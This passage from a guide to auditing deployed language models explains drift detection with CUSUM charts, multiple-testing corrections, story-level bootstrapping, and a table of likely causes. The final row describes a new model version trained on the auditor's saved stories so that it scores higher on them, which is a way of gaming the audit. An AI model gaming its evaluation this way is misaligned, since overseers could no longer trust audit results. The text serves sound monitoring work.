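Here *dₜ* is the difference between the audited and reference models in batch *t*, *m* is the usual difference, and *k* is an allowance for ordinary variation. The total *S* starts at zero and can't fall below it, so a long quiet period doesn't hide a later rise. The auditor raises an alarm when *S* goes above a threshold, *h*.

A common choice for *k* is half the shift that the auditor wants to detect, which gives *k* = .005 here. With a usual difference of .005, each batch adds the amount by which its difference exceeds .010. If the standard deviation of the differences is .006, a threshold of three standard deviations is .018. The chart below uses an invented series in which the model changes after batch 5.

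| Batch | Difference | Difference − .010 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .002 | −.008 | 0 |
| 2 | .012 | +.002 | .002 |
| 3 | .003 | −.007 | 0 |
| 4 | .008 | −.002 | 0 |
| 5 | .001 | −.009 | 0 |
| 6 | .017 | +.007 | .007 |
| 7 | .012 | +.002 | .009 |
| 8 | .021 | +.011 | .020 |

The total passes .018 in batch 8. A rule that waited for a single result three standard deviations above normal would not have triggered, because no batch reached the required difference of .023. The total was last at zero in batch 5, which suggests that the change happened after that batch.

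In the worked audit, the difference of .020 in batch 3 would bring the total to only .010. That difference is a good reason to look more closely at the model, but the chart would need at least one more high batch before raising an alarm.

By a standard approximation, these settings produce about one false alarm every 700 batches and detect a shift of .010 after about four batches on average. Both figures assume that the differences follow a bell curve, that one batch's noise doesn't affect the next, and that the auditor knows the usual difference and spread. An auditor who estimates these from a handful of batches could get many more false alarms. To detect falls as well as rises, the auditor needs a second chart with the signs reversed, which roughly doubles the number of false alarms.

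### False alarms from watching many series

Auditors rarely watch just one series. The GPF-LIVENEWS pilot had 23 models, six dimensions of identity and seven question types, or 966 combinations. Testing each one at the 5% level would produce about 48 false alarms per batch if nothing had changed. A CUSUM chart for each would do better, but if each chart gave one false alarm in 700 batches, all 966 together would still give more than one per batch. Raising the threshold from three standard deviations to five would cut this to about one every 20 batches across the whole audit, but would increase the average delay in detecting a shift of .010 from about four batches to about seven.

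For tests on a single batch, the auditor could divide the 5% by the number of tests, as with the six BBC languages. But with 966 tests, a result would have to be about 4.05 standard deviations from normal to raise an alarm, and the auditor would miss many real changes. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and aims to keep the expected share of false alarms among all alarms at or below a chosen level, such as 5%.

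1. The auditor sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest.
2. The auditor compares the first with 5% × 1/*m*, the second with 5% × 2/*m*, and so on, where *m* is the number of tests.
3. The auditor finds the last *p*-value that is no larger than its limit, and accepts that result and all those before it.

For five tests with *p*-values of .001, .008, .020, .030 and .600, the limits are .01, .02, .03, .04 and .05. The method accepts the first four results, while using a limit of .01 for every test (5% divided by five) would accept only the first two.

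Dominus used this method to test which of 527 ForecastBench entries did better or worse than the market price they had seen. After the correction, 442 did significantly worse and none did significantly better. Without it, the superforecasters and a system from the company Cassi would have counted as better, but Dominus estimates that chance alone would have produced about two such results.

Dominus still considers those two results worth reporting without the correction, because other people had singled out both entries before the analysis. An auditor can get a similar benefit by choosing a few main series in advance, such as one overall score per model. The auditor can then treat changes in the other series as leads to check in the next batch.

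### Counting stories instead of answers

All these calculations go wrong if the auditor overestimates how much independent evidence a batch contains. In GPF-LIVENEWS, 20 stories produce 840 response bundles per model. A story about a bitter dispute over abortion can raise the scores of all 42 of its bundles. If bundles from the same story have a correlation of only .10, the adjustment used earlier for NewsGuard's claims is 1 + 41 × .10 = 5.1. The 840 bundles then carry about as much information as 165 independent ones, and the true standard error is more than twice what a formula that assumes independence would give.

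Treating the story as the unit of sampling solves most of this problem. One way to do so is with a bootstrap, which estimates noise by repeatedly resampling the data, in this case whole stories.

1. A program draws 20 stories at random from the 20 in the batch. It can draw the same story more than once, so some appear twice and others not at all.
2. For every story it draws, it keeps all the prompts and the answers from both the audited and reference models.
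3. It calculates the difference between the two models' average scores.
4. It repeats this several thousand times. The standard deviation of the results is the standard error of the difference.

Several articles about the same event should count as one story, because the number of results can mislead. Murphy's 791 scored outcomes came from 355 distinct questions, since many questions had several deadlines and some appeared in both rounds. He warns that resampling the outcomes individually ignores the connections between them. The weather questions all concerned French stations, whose temperatures had an average correlation of .93, so an unusually warm week could change many of the answers together.

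Even a very large batch covers only one week's news, so the auditor still needs several batches to learn how much scores normally vary between weeks.

### Matching the evidence to a cause

The table below combines the reference models with repeated questions and an endpoint test. It applies only to movements too large for chance to be a good explanation. Each row gives the cause to investigate first, but two things can change in the same week.

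| Audited model on new stories | Frozen references on new stories | Repeated questions | Endpoint test | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves | Move by a similar amount | No change | No change | News mix |
| Moves | No change | Audited model moves | Change | New weights or serving software |
| No change | Move | Audited model moves | Change | Model change hidden by the news mix |
| Moves | No change | Audited model moves | No change | New system prompt, filter or search tool |
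| Moves | No change | No change | No change | Stories that affect this model more than the references, or a model change limited to new subjects |
| Moves | Move by very different amounts | No change | No change | Unusual mix of stories that affects each model differently |
| Moves | Move | All models move | No change | Auditor's prompts, software or scoring |
| No change | No change | No change | Change | Technical change with no effect on the audited behaviour |
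| No change, but a higher score on saved stories | No change on new or saved stories | No change | Change | New version trained on the saved stories |
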